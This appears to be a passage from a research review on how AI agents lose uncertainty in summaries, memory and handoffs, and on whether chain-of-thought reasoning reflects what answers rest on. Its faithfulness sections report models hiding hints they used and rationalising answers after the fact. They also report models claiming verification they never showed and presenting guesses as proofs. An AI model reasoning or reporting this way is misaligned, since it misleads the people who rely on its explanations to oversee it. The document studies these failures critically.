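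Agent memory makes such losses permanent. Products such as mem0 and LangMem extract facts from conversations and store them for later sessions. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave both products casual, tentative remarks that a fictional employee, Alice, had been promoted to administrator. For all five phrasings tested, both products stored a confident statement that she was an administrator. A system that stored each remark word for word kept the tentative wording.

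This can cause harm even when the original remark was true. In another test, Alice had been an administrator but later lost the role in a session that the memory product did not process. The stored fact included no sign that it might be out of date, and an agent that controlled access wrongly approved 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the correction came in the same session as the remark, the agent approved none.

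How common this is depends on the material. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) examined faulty memories from two sources. Of 20 from conversations constructed to contain hearsay, 11 had lost a hedge, an attribution or another qualification. Of 29 from business email, only 2 had lost one, and most of the others were simply false. One person labelled the memories, and a second pass over 40 of them matched the first only 70% of the time, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact shares.

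The same study found that models are poor at catching these losses. Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether stored memories would mislead a later reader, and it missed 14 of the 20 that the human labeller had marked as misleading. It often wrote in its explanations that the core fact was accurate, but a checker that looks only for false statements will pass a memory that has lost its hedge.

Storing a conclusion without its uncertainty can also affect what evidence an agent collects later. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sees a service time out repeatedly and stores "API X failed", discarding the possibility of a temporary fault. The agent then acts on that conclusion, and its actions produce observations that seem to support it. *Belief Memory* proposes storing several possible conclusions with a probability for each, and reports promising gains in long conversations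 and simulated household tasks.

Another option is to keep the original record. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents that could choose whether to retain, delete or consolidate their memories mostly retained the original episodes, and did better than agents forced to consolidate. But the record grows for as long as the agent works, so some of it eventually has to be compressed.

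### Confidence laundering

A handoff can lose doubt even when nothing is reworded. Suppose an agent gives the same three search queries probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 in one case, and 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 in another. If it sends the most probable query each time, the search tool receives exactly the same text, although the second choice was almost a three-way tie. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* to explain what they call confidence laundering, in which a fragile decision can turn into a tidy tool call or answer that later components rely on too much. A later component can estimate how risky the query looks, but if it sees only the query, it must give the same estimate in both cases.

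Shi and colleagues compared ways of passing on uncertainty. They had Qwen-1.5B, a small model, answer questions that require combining several facts, using a web search. They sampled 20 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and counted a question as highly uncertain if its answers were spread widely over the groups. They then tested how well a separate predictor could identify the highly uncertain questions from the information in the handoff.

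| Information in the handoff | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 0.703 |
| Answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 0.767 |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| Answer and a signal from the model's hidden states | 0.874 | 0.893 |

The accuracy column may make the first three look better than they are. In a related analysis of 600 questions, 79% counted as highly uncertain. If the same cut-off applied here, a predictor that always answered "uncertain" would be about as accurate as the one that received a written description.

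Shi and colleagues conclude that a single confidence score usually loses too much information. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because the predictor's target was based on a single number, the entropy of the 20 answers, which measures how spread out they are. Passing on that number would have given an AUROC of 1, so the result shows that the score they did pass on was poor. The target also did not measure whether the answers were correct, so a model that gave the same wrong answer 20 times would have counted as certain.

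A single number doesn't show what the doubt is about, and this is the better argument against using one. In the delivery example, the probability of a late delivery was 0.62. An agent that receives only that figure and then learns that the plant is open can't work out the new probability. With the full set of figures, it could lower the forecast to 0.2, assuming the same one-in-five chance of delay whenever the part is in stock. If it instead learned that the plant was definitely closed, it could raise the forecast to 0.725. A receiver also can't tell from two agents' numbers whether both relied on the same newspaper.

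*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, tests a handoff in which new evidence arrives afterwards. The first model passes on several candidate answers, a probability for each, and a compressed version of its hidden states. With Qwen3-8B on four sets of questions, this method corrected more initially wrong answers than passing on only the probabilities or a 128-token text summary, and its final answers were the most accurate. So information beyond the probabilities helped the receiver use new evidence, although a longer summary might have narrowed the gap.

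### What a handoff can carry

The carriers differ in how much they preserve and in what a receiver can do with it.

| Carrier | What it preserves | What the receiver can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge in words | That the claim is doubtful, and roughly how doubtful | Discount the claim or look for confirmation | Easily lost in rewriting, and models interpret it differently |
| Number | The degree of doubt | Combine it with other probabilities or compare it with a threshold | No source or reason, and often poor calibration |
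| List of reasons and sources | What the claim rests on | Check the weakest point, spot shared sources, revise when one fails | Takes up space and may leave out the real reason |
| Internal activations | Traces of the alternatives the model was considering | Estimate the risk or revise the answer, using trained components | Needs access to the model, and people can't read it |

The effect of a verbal hedge depends on the phrase and the model. Kwon put different versions of the false claim about Alice directly in the prompts of five models. When the claim had no hedge, every model wrongly approved 81% of requests, a figure set by the mix of requests. With "probably", the rate fell to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but only to between 24% and 40% for the other three. With "reportedly", it stayed at 81% for four of the five models.

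The models' explanations suggest different reasons for this. In 18 of the 19 cases examined where Sonnet approved a request after "reportedly", its explanation mentioned that the claim was unverified, so it appears to have registered the hedge without acting on it. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B also received the hedge, but their explanations never mentioned that the claim was unverified.

People, too, are only moderately sensitive to hedges. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to check a model's reasoning about a moral question. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of the explanations with hedged wording and 40.5% of those with confident wording, while their trust in the model hardly differed. These figures appear to include explanations without errors, so part of the difference may come from false alarms.

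Numbers are easier to combine, but they are only as reliable as the model that produces them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that an agent generates its stated confidence from a context it has partly written itself, and that another agent may then treat the figure as evidence. The small models described earlier would pass on their overconfidence in this way. The survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes multi-agent debates in which agents list their remaining uncertainties as well as their confidence before a final judgment.

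Reasons and sources are more likely to survive restatement if the writer states them explicitly. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 claims in two forms, with the source and degree of certainty either in brackets or in labelled fields such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". A model then had to compress each claim, together with seven unrelated notes, to a total of 25 or 12 words. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the qualification survived in 30% of cases with labelled fields and 14% with brackets. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56% and 41%. A second set of 60 claims, with the prediction registered in advance, gave almost the same difference on Haiku.

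Padding the bracketed version with irrelevant text did not help, but stating the source and certainty in full sentences worked about as well as labels. Labels also let a simple program check for missing fields. Labels did badly when sources disagreed, because each record had only one field for the source. Even with labels, Haiku lost the qualification in 70% of cases, often because it dropped the whole claim. With more room, the format made little difference.

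Other proposals change what the summariser tries to keep. *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (2026) suggests storing each claim with its evidence, its confidence and the passage it came from. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) prompts the summariser to include the comparisons and caveats a reader needs to interpret each point in a financial summary.

Internal activations preserved the most in the two studies by Shi and colleagues, but they suit a narrow range of systems. *LProp* trains its components for one model, and they may not work with another. Companies that use models through a commercial interface usually can't access hidden states. To check a handoff, people also need readable reasons.

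### Restoring a warning

A hedge restored to a summary may be lost again the next time the summary is compressed. In a small pilot for *Explicit, Not Longer*, a model repaired 8 of 10 notes by restoring the missing qualifications, mostly in brackets, but none of the final verdicts on the stored memories changed.

A warning that survives can also cause needless doubt. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon labeled Alice's stored access level as unverified. The agent could grant a request, deny it, or escalate it to someone else. The table shows, in percent, how often the agent wrongly granted a request when the stored level was false, and how often it escalated needlessly when the level was correct.

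| Model | Wrong grants, no label | Wrong grants, label | Needless escalations, label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 18 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77 | 33 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77 | 71 | 19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77 | 77 | 14 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77 | 77 | 0 |

Without the label, no model escalated a request needlessly. The two Claude models responded most to the warning, but their performance also dropped the most when the memory was right. The low-confidence tags described earlier had a similar drawback.

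The break-even formula for those tags roughly shows when this label is worth using. For Sonnet, the label prevents 59 wrong grants per 100 requests when the memory is false and causes 42 needless escalations per 100 when it is true. If both mistakes were equally harmful, the label would help only if more than 42 / (59 + 42) = 42% of the labelled memories were false. For Haiku, the threshold would be 63%. In access control, a wrong grant usually does more harm than a needless escalation, which lowers both thresholds.

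A stronger warning did not improve the models' judgment. When Kwon told them that the stored level was unreliable and that they should escalate any decision that depended on it, wrong grants fell to zero. But all five models also escalated every request when the memory was correct, because they had no other information about Alice's access level.

It was more selective to preserve the hedge when the memory was first written. Kwon told the model that extracts facts for the memory to keep the speaker's degree of certainty. For hearsay, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10% and escalations rose from 35% to 70%. For confident statements from reliable sources, the agent made no wrong grants and no escalations. The warning appeared only where the speaker had been unsure, so it helped the agent tell weak claims from strong ones.

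Preserving a hedge doesn't establish whether the claim is true. When Kwon gave three of the models access to an authoritative staff directory as well as the memory, they made no wrong grants and no needless escalations, even without a warning. The directory was always right in this experiment. A second source that had copied the false memory would not have protected the agents in this way.

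## Whether the written reasoning shows what a conclusion rests on

If summaries lose hedges, one remedy is to keep the full chain of thought so that a later reader can see what each conclusion rests on. This helps only if the chain shows what the model actually relied on. Faithfulness is the degree to which a written chain of thought reflects what produced the answer. A chain can be unfaithful even if it reads well and ends in the right answer.

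### Mention, influence and reliance

Researchers test at least three claims under this name. The first, mention, is that the text includes whatever influenced the answer. If the user remarked that this supplier is always late, and the remark raised the forecast, the text should include it. The second, influence, is that the written steps changed the answer, or at least the model's confidence in it. The third, reliance, is that the model based its answer on the premises it wrote down. In the delivery example, the model would have to base its forecast on the closed plant and the missing part, and the forecast would have to fall if the news report proved false.

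Tracking support through the text works only if the model's conclusions depend on the reasons it writes down. Suppose the model predicted a delay because of the user's remark and then used the news report to justify it. A reader who learns that the plant is open would lower the forecast from 0.62 to 0.2. But the model may keep predicting a delay and give another reason, because its prediction never depended on the argument whose uncertainty the reader was tracking.

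Sometimes a reader can ignore all this and judge the argument on the page. A valid proof is valid even if the model guessed the theorem first. But the strength of an argument from evidence also depends on what the writer left out. If the model had found three reports that the plant was open and cited only the one report that it had closed, it would have quoted its source accurately, but 0.8 would be far too high.

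Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* that whether a chain of thought acknowledges a suggestion does not reliably show whether the chain influenced the answer. They added a suggested answer to multiple-choice questions, either as a Stanford professor's opinion or as metadata. When a model switched to that answer, they measured the answer's probability after each written step. In two small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the chain often led the model towards the suggested answer without acknowledging the suggestion. In QwQ-32B, the probability was already high before the first step and stayed high, even when the chain acknowledged the suggestion.

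### Hints that the text leaves out

In April 2025, Anthropic tested whether two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, mention the hints they use in their written reasoning. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, some pointing to a wrong answer, and checked whether the models used them. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. For more worrying hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the figures were 41% and 19%. Chains that omitted the hint were longer on average, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space. A later replication could not reproduce R1's figures and found that the rates depend heavily on which model judges the chains, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

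A hint is evidence, sometimes good evidence, so written reasoning that omits it misrepresents the support for the answer. Anthropic describes a question about what increases cancer risk, with a hint that wrongly points to fish. The model writes a long explanation of why fish is the right answer and never mentions the hint. If two models did this, their explanations would look like independent support, although both came from the same hint in the prompt.

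When a model was rewarded for correct answers to hard mathematics and coding problems, it mentioned the hints it used more often at first. The rate rose by 63% in relative terms on one set of questions and 41% on another, then levelled off at 28% and 20%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose them in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

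Anthropic acknowledges that these questions were easy enough for a model to use the hint without writing any reasoning. We can therefore infer little from the low rates about tasks in which a model has to work through its evidence in writing.

### Contradictory answers to reversed questions

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for the problem in ordinary questions. The study used 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where answering Yes to both or No to both is a contradiction. Each model answered every question ten times, writing out its reasoning each time.

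Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered No in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning in one of them that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered No in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents.

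A pair counted as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards Yes or No on questions of that type. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37% for DeepSeek R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens had only two such pairs, or 0.04%.

Arcuschin and colleagues call this implicit post-hoc rationalisation, in which a model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes it from spurious chains, whose steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer. The contradictions could also arise because changing the order of the names changes which facts a model recalls, in which case the chain may accurately show which facts the model used. In the median model, 18% of the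 unfaithful pairs had the same facts but different arguments, which recall can't explain. Another 52% differed only in the facts, so recall could explain them, although the facts tended to change in the direction that supported the answer.

A chain of thought can be faithful even if the model settled on its answer early. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut chains short to see whether the answer still changed as more steps were added, but noted that reasoning written after the decision can still describe it correctly. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers stayed the same with and without a chain mostly when the model had a strong prior belief, whereas unfaithful chains were more common when the belief was weak. An unchanged answer is therefore a poor test of faithfulness. The recoveries from inserted errors described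 earlier also illustrate this, because a model that ignores a false step has reasoned well even though its answer doesn't follow from the text.

More thinking did not remove the contradictions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had two unfaithful pairs with a budget of 1,024 tokens and nine with 64,000. It declined to answer at least once because it lacked information on 27% of questions with the short budget and 6.5% with the long one. Arcuschin and colleagues found that in some cases the longer chain replaced this refusal with made-up reasons for Yes or No. Nine pairs are very few, but when a model replaces "I don't know" with an argument, the written reasoning no longer shows later steps that the answer was uncertain.

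### Guesses written up as proofs

The same study contains the clearest examples of a weak intermediate conclusion written as if it were a strong one. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off, worked on a problem from the 2024 Putnam, a US university mathematics competition. The problem is to find every positive integer n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers a, b and c. The model found a solution for n = 1. For n = 2 it tried a = 1 and b = 2, which gives 14, and found that no whole number c works. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there are no solutions for any n of 2 or more.

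The answer is right, but the model had established only that n = 1 works and that one combination of numbers fails for n = 2. The rest was a guess. The model never wrote down that doubt, so no summary could have preserved it.

Arcuschin and colleagues call such steps unfaithful illogical shortcuts. To find these shortcuts, they gave six models 215 Putnam problems whose answers are hard to guess and kept only the solutions with correct answers. Another model then examined each step. A step counted as a shortcut if it was obviously invalid, the answer depended on it, and the solution never acknowledged or retracted it. One of the researchers reviewed every flagged solution.

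The other examples vary in how easy they are to spot:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off, gave the sum 2 + 4 + 8 + … as −2, using a formula that doesn't apply to sums that grow without limit. It still arrived at the correct fraction.
- Qwen 72B called two numbers roots of unity, which they are not, and then reported finding the answer "after testing and verifying", although it showed no test.
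- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking on, needed to show that a determinant was not zero. It observed that the determinant is a perfect square, but zero is a perfect square too.

The table shows how many correct solutions contained at least one shortcut.

| Model | Solutions with a shortcut | Reasoning counterpart | Solutions with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 13 of 69 (19%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 5 of 114 (4%) |
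| DeepSeek V3 | 3 of 81 (4%) | DeepSeek R1 | 2 of 172 (1%) |
| Qwen 72B | 10 of 41 (24%) | QwQ-32B Preview | 1 of 115 (1%) |

The published rates for the Qwen models are 8.7% and 2.4%, but each divides a model's count by the other model's number of correct answers. This apparent mix-up made the reasoning model's advantage look smaller than it was. The table gives the corrected rates.

A shortcut can be risky even when the answer is correct. Arcuschin and colleagues took the 13 problems on which Claude had used a shortcut with thinking off and generated two new solutions to each. Of these 26 solutions, 17 contained shortcuts, and only 5 of those 17 reached the right answer. Since 13 of the 26 reached it overall, 8 of the 9 solutions without a shortcut must have done so. The sample is small, but it suggests that the shortcut was a guess that often failed, and that a reader who recognised it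 would have good reason to doubt the answer.

Claude could often recognise its own shortcuts when asked. In separate chats, it flagged 17 of its 21 shortcut steps as clearly illogical, along with 88 of its 1,240 other steps (7%). The weaker models did worse, with Qwen 72B recognising 3 of 14 shortcuts and DeepSeek V3 none of 4. Arcuschin and colleagues take this to suggest that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But recognising a bad step in a separate chat doesn't show that the model had any doubt about it while writing it. And because shortcuts were rare, only 16% of Claude's flags were on shortcuts, well below the 36% to 67% at which Theron's low-confidence tags would begin to help.

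The study attributes the shortcuts partly to training that rewards correct final answers but not valid steps or honesty about them, and predicts that the shortcuts will continue unless this training changes. However, in its own results, the models trained this way took fewer shortcuts than their counterparts, possibly because they used their longer reasoning to work through more of the steps. All six models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

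### Which sentences change the answer

Another way to find out what an answer rests on is to remove parts of the chain and see how the answer changes. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) did this sentence by sentence for a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. The experiment used ten competition mathematics problems that the model solved in 25% to 75% of attempts. Each problem had one correct and one incorrect chain, and the chains averaged 144 sentences.

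For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that included it and 100 that started from just before it. From the second set, they kept those in which the model wrote something with a different meaning at that point. The importance of the sentence is the difference between the two distributions of final answers, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

importance = Σ q(a) × ln( q(a) / p(a) )

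Here p(a) is how often the model reaches answer a with the sentence, q(a) is how often it does so without it, and the sum runs over all answers. Suppose the model answers 19 in 80% of continuations with the sentence and 20 in the rest. Without the sentence, it answers 19 in 40% and 20 in 60%. The sentence's importance is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. If a sentence doesn't change how often the model reaches each answer, its importance is zero.

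The most important sentences set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those where the model backtracked from an earlier idea. Calculations mattered less, because once the model had chosen a plan, it usually carried out the same calculations anyway. An older method, which stops the model after each sentence and has it answer immediately, had made calculations look most important.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, from five digits of four bits each, but overlooked the leading zero. In sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal instead, and the proportion of continuations that reached the right answer rose sharply. It calculated that the number is 419,430, which needs 19 bits. After pointing out the conflict with its earlier answer, it checked its arithmetic and found the leading zero.

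Sentence 13 strongly influenced the answer but did not support it, because deciding to convert a number is not evidence that it has 19 bits. The support came from the conversion itself, which scored lower because it was nearly inevitable after sentence 13. Similarly, in the delivery example, "let me check the supplier's orders" might determine the forecast, but the support would come from the cancelled shipments.

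Good evidence can also have no measurable influence. If two independent newspapers report that the plant is closed, removing either report may barely change the forecast, so both would score close to zero. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully handle answers with several sufficient causes. A user's insistence, on the other hand, might score highly while supporting nothing. Measuring influence can show that a model relies on a premise, but not whether it gives that premise the right weight.

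Bogdan and colleagues also looked for direct connections between sentences by blocking the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measuring how the word probabilities in each later sentence changed. In the binary example, this linked the wrong answer of 20 to the sentence stating the conflict and to the one explaining the mistake. Such links are closer to what a record of premises would need. However, the results of the two methods correlated only weakly, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences close together, and blocking attention puts the model in a situation that never occurred in training.

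### Reading the answer before the text gives it

A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from a network's internal activations. If a probe can predict a model's final answer long before the text points to one, the later steps probably didn't produce that answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions. At each point in the reasoning, it compared the probe's prediction with what another model predicted from the text so far, and with the answer the original model gave when made to stop reasoning there.

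On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, while the model reading the text often could not yet tell the answer. When R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe assigned more than 90% probability to the final answer before R1 wrote its first word, and continued to do so throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance, and in R1 their accuracy rose at nearly the same rate.

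Earlier attempts had found little sign that models' answers changed as they wrote. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite work in which chat models' confidence in the final answer often stayed flat throughout the chain, and they found the same in their own tests of instruction-tuned models on easier tasks. Some failures had more to do with the probes used. Boppana and colleagues found that simple probes reading one position at a time had near-chance accuracy, which rose only when the probe could combine activations from the whole text so far.

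Phrases of reconsideration seem to carry some information about the model's internal state. In 215 of 522 R1 responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up 2.0% of steps in these responses and 4.5% in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such phrases usually reflect genuine uncertainty, though the 2.0% rate in the confident responses is too high to assume that every "wait" does. They also found no consistent relation in time between these phrases and shifts in the probe's prediction. Frequent reconsiderations therefore suggest that the model was less sure of its answer, but they don't show which step caused the doubt.

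The probe predicts what the model will answer, not how well supported that answer is. A model that recalls a fact correctly may have good support for it from the start. But its text compares four options even though the answer rests on memory, so a reader who checks the comparison isn't checking what supports the answer.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence about sports is plausible. Probes on the activations just before the chain of thought predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. The researchers then steered the models away from correct answers by adding the probe's direction to their activations as they wrote, which changed more than half of the answers. Adding random directions of the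 same size also changed some answers, but always fewer.

They sorted the chains that led to wrong answers by whether the premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them. Some chains stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow, which a careful reader can catch. Others invented a false premise from which the wrong answer did follow. A checker that tests only the inferences would pass those chains, and a system that tracks support would find no weak step unless it also checked the premise against a source. A third group had both faults, and it grew as the push became stronger.

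The steering was artificial, so the study doesn't show how often models invent premises on their own. The steering also continued throughout the chain, which makes it hard to separate its effect on the answer from its effect on the reasoning. Cox and colleagues reply that some chains had true premises and a changed conclusion, which shows that the answer can change without support from the text. They had little success in steering the one reasoning model they tried.

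### When the task needs the written steps

Most of the evidence that written reasoning doesn't show what a conclusion rests on comes from questions a model can answer without it. But several experiments support the view that a model has to use its written reasoning when a question is too hard to answer directly.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave models small systems of equations, such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C and C = 1 + 2, and asked for A. Before the chain of thought began, probes could read the correct value of C from Qwen2.5-7B about half the time, B 23% of the time and A 18%. During the chain, probes could read all three with 100% accuracy, and the values became readable in the order the model worked them out. The final answer changed when the researchers altered the activations for the written steps, but not when they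 altered those for the question. The models saw three worked examples in the same format, so the experiment shows what happens when they follow a fixed method rather than choose their own.

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) used harder questions and free-form chains to test whether the content of the text matters or just its length and style. They gave five open reasoning models their own chains back and asked for an immediate answer. The full chain raised accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points compared with no chain. Random text of the same length changed accuracy by −4 to +4 points, and a chain from another question changed it by −18 to +3 points.

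This is good evidence of influence, but not good evidence that the models grew more confident because their conclusions had more support. Their confidence rose as the chain went on, whether the final answer was right or wrong. On one of the two question sets, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers even shrank. On 4% to 11% of questions, the answer changed from right to wrong during the chain.

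The studies of activations also fit the reply. In the steering study, probes applied before the chain of thought did worst on logical deduction (AUROC 0.69 to 0.88), the task where written reasoning helped most. The contrast between recall and graduate-level science questions in R1 is consistent with this, although on the science questions GPT-OSS-120B's answer could still be decoded from its activations before its text showed it.

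But even when a model needs its written steps to reach an answer, some of those steps may misrepresent their support. The Putnam problems are far too hard for most models to solve without writing, and the shortcuts still appeared there. A necessary step shows which result the model used next, but not whether the model derived that result or guessed it. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore recommend using chains of thought to discount unreliable answers, but not to certify good ones. A visible gap in the argument is a reason for doubt, but the absence of gaps is much weaker evidence that the conclusion has the support it appears to have.

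Which tasks need written steps also depends on the model. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, Boppana and colleagues could predict the final answer earlier in the chain for larger models. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its Astra model had become much better at completing tasks without written reasoning, so a problem that one model can solve only with written steps may not require them in the next model.

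## Recording which conclusions rest on which

Even a faithful chain of thought rarely specifies which earlier steps each conclusion relies on. If the news report about the plant turns out to be wrong, someone has to reread the whole chain to see what else must change. A premise link is a record that one step relies on an earlier one. With a complete set of links, a program could find every affected conclusion at once. But recording them takes effort, and there is a serious argument that people, at least, are right not to do it.

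### Harman on forgotten reasons

The philosopher Gilbert Harman made that argument in *Change in View* (1986), where he compared two theories of rational belief. The foundations theory requires people to keep track of their original justifications and to abandon any belief that lacks an adequate one. The coherence theory lets them keep a belief until they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good. Feldman (1989), who reviewed the book, gives the argument roughly as follows:

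1. In general, people can't remember their justifications.
2. They shouldn't try to, because it would clutter their minds with information they don't need.
3. The foundations theory therefore implies that people should abandon most of their beliefs.
4. This is implausible, so the coherence theory is better.

Psychologists have given people false information, later told them it was false, and found that many kept the beliefs they had formed from it. According to *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992), Harman took such experiments to show that people don't record what their beliefs rest on, so they can't tell when new evidence undermines one. These cases are difficult for Harman because his theory makes it rational for people to keep such beliefs. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) defends the more intuitive judgement that keeping them is irrational.

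Feldman objects that people often gain a new justification for a belief after losing the original one, an obvious alternative that Harman left out. For example, Feldman no longer knew why he believed that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected him. By contrast, if he believed that next Sunday's picnic would be sunny, with neither a forecast nor a track record of being right about such things, his belief would be unjustified.

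An agent that finds "supplier's plant closed" in its notes is in a similar position. If most of its past notes proved right, it has some reason to trust this one. But it can't tell from that record whether this note came from one newspaper or five.

*Harman's hardness arguments* (Millgram, 1991) criticises the general pattern of arguing that one method is too hard, so the other must be the rational one. Even if the pattern is sound for people, it has little bearing on a reasoner that can easily keep records.

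### Truth maintenance systems

Seven years before Harman's book, the computer scientist Jon Doyle had described a program that keeps exactly these records. A truth maintenance system, also called a reason maintenance system, stores claims together with the reasons for them. Each reason lists the claims that the system must accept, and any that it must not accept, for a further claim to follow. For the delivery, the reasons might be:

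1. Accept that the plant is closed (A) if a newspaper reported it and has not withdrawn the report.
2. Accept that the part will run out (C) if A is accepted.
3. Accept that the delivery will slip (D) if C is accepted.

If the newspaper withdraws its report, the first reason no longer applies, so the system drops A, then C, then D. If a second newspaper had also reported the closure, A would still have a valid reason and all three claims would stay.

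The system also requires every accepted claim to have a noncircular argument behind it. Suppose a model concludes from a report that a plant closed, writes "plant closed" in its notes, and later cites the notes as evidence of the closure. The note rests on the original conclusion, so it can't keep that conclusion accepted once the report is gone.

Such a system either accepts a claim or doesn't. It would accept D whether the newspaper was 80% or 99.9% reliable, so it passes retractions on to the conclusions that depend on them, but not degrees of doubt. It also doesn't interpret the claims, so the reasoner has to supply the reasons and point out any contradictions.

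The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors objected that keeping track of sources takes far more effort than it is worth, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. Doyle replied that Gärdenfors had not analyzed how much effort it takes. With simple reasons like the second and third above, the time for an update grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs, and usually much more slowly. Gärdenfors preferred to rank beliefs by how reluctant the reasoner should be to give them up. Doyle argued that if such a ranking captures everything that recorded reasons do, keeping it up to date should take about as much effort.

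*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* later proved that the two theories are mathematically equivalent, which suggests that the choice between them is partly a matter of convenience. Pollock and Gillies, however, argue in *Belief Revision and Epistemology* that a proper account of belief revision must refer to the arguments behind the beliefs.

### Whether the argument applies to a model

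A model whose reasoning stays in its context doesn't need to remember why it concluded that the plant was closed, because it can still read the sentence about the news report. So Harman's point about limited memory mostly doesn't apply until a summary replaces the text, which happens regularly on long tasks.

His point about clutter still applies to models, though for a different reason. A model can store a great deal, but irrelevant text can distract it, as when Qwen3-8B lost count in Serval's ledger task. The context also doesn't show which reason supports which conclusion. A chain of 144 sentences, the average length in the study of sentence importance described earlier, has 10,296 pairs of an earlier and a later sentence, and presumably the earlier sentence is a premise for the later one in few of them.

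Doyle points out that a reasoner can record its reasons without having to use them. A system could therefore store the reasons outside the model's context and look them up only when a premise comes into doubt. However, the model may never consult the record, even if the record is perfect.

Gärdenfors's claim that people rarely withdraw justifications seems less true of reasoning models, which often backtrack. Links between conclusions are also useful when a model withdraws nothing. To get from an 80% chance of a closed plant to a 62% chance of a late delivery, a model has to take into account that the second claim depends on the first.

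Some philosophers hold that merely believing something provides some justification for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* connects this view with people's limited memory. The principle would be risky for a language model, since a claim could gain support simply because the model had already written it.

### Argument maps

An argument map is a diagram that shows claims as nodes, and reasons and objections as links between them. A good map also distinguishes premises that support a conclusion only in combination from reasons that support it separately. For example, "the plant is closed" is a reason to expect a missing part only when combined with "the plant makes that part". Two independent newspaper reports that the plant is closed count separately, because either would be some evidence of the closure without the other.

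The delivery example, with a second route to a late delivery added, would look like this:

| Claim | What it rests on | How the premises combine |
|---|---|---|
| A: the plant is closed | The news report | A single reason |
| C: the part will run out | A, and "if the plant is closed, the part will run out" | Only together |
| D: the delivery will slip | C, and "without the part, the delivery will slip" | Only together |
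| D, by another route | "A strike will stop the lorries" | Separately from the row above |

Two premises may support a conclusion jointly, so that the reason fails if either premise does, or they may be separate reasons, so that one still stands if the other fails. A truth maintenance system can represent the first case as one reason that lists both premises and the second as two reasons for the same conclusion. Plain arrows from each premise to the conclusion would look the same in both cases.

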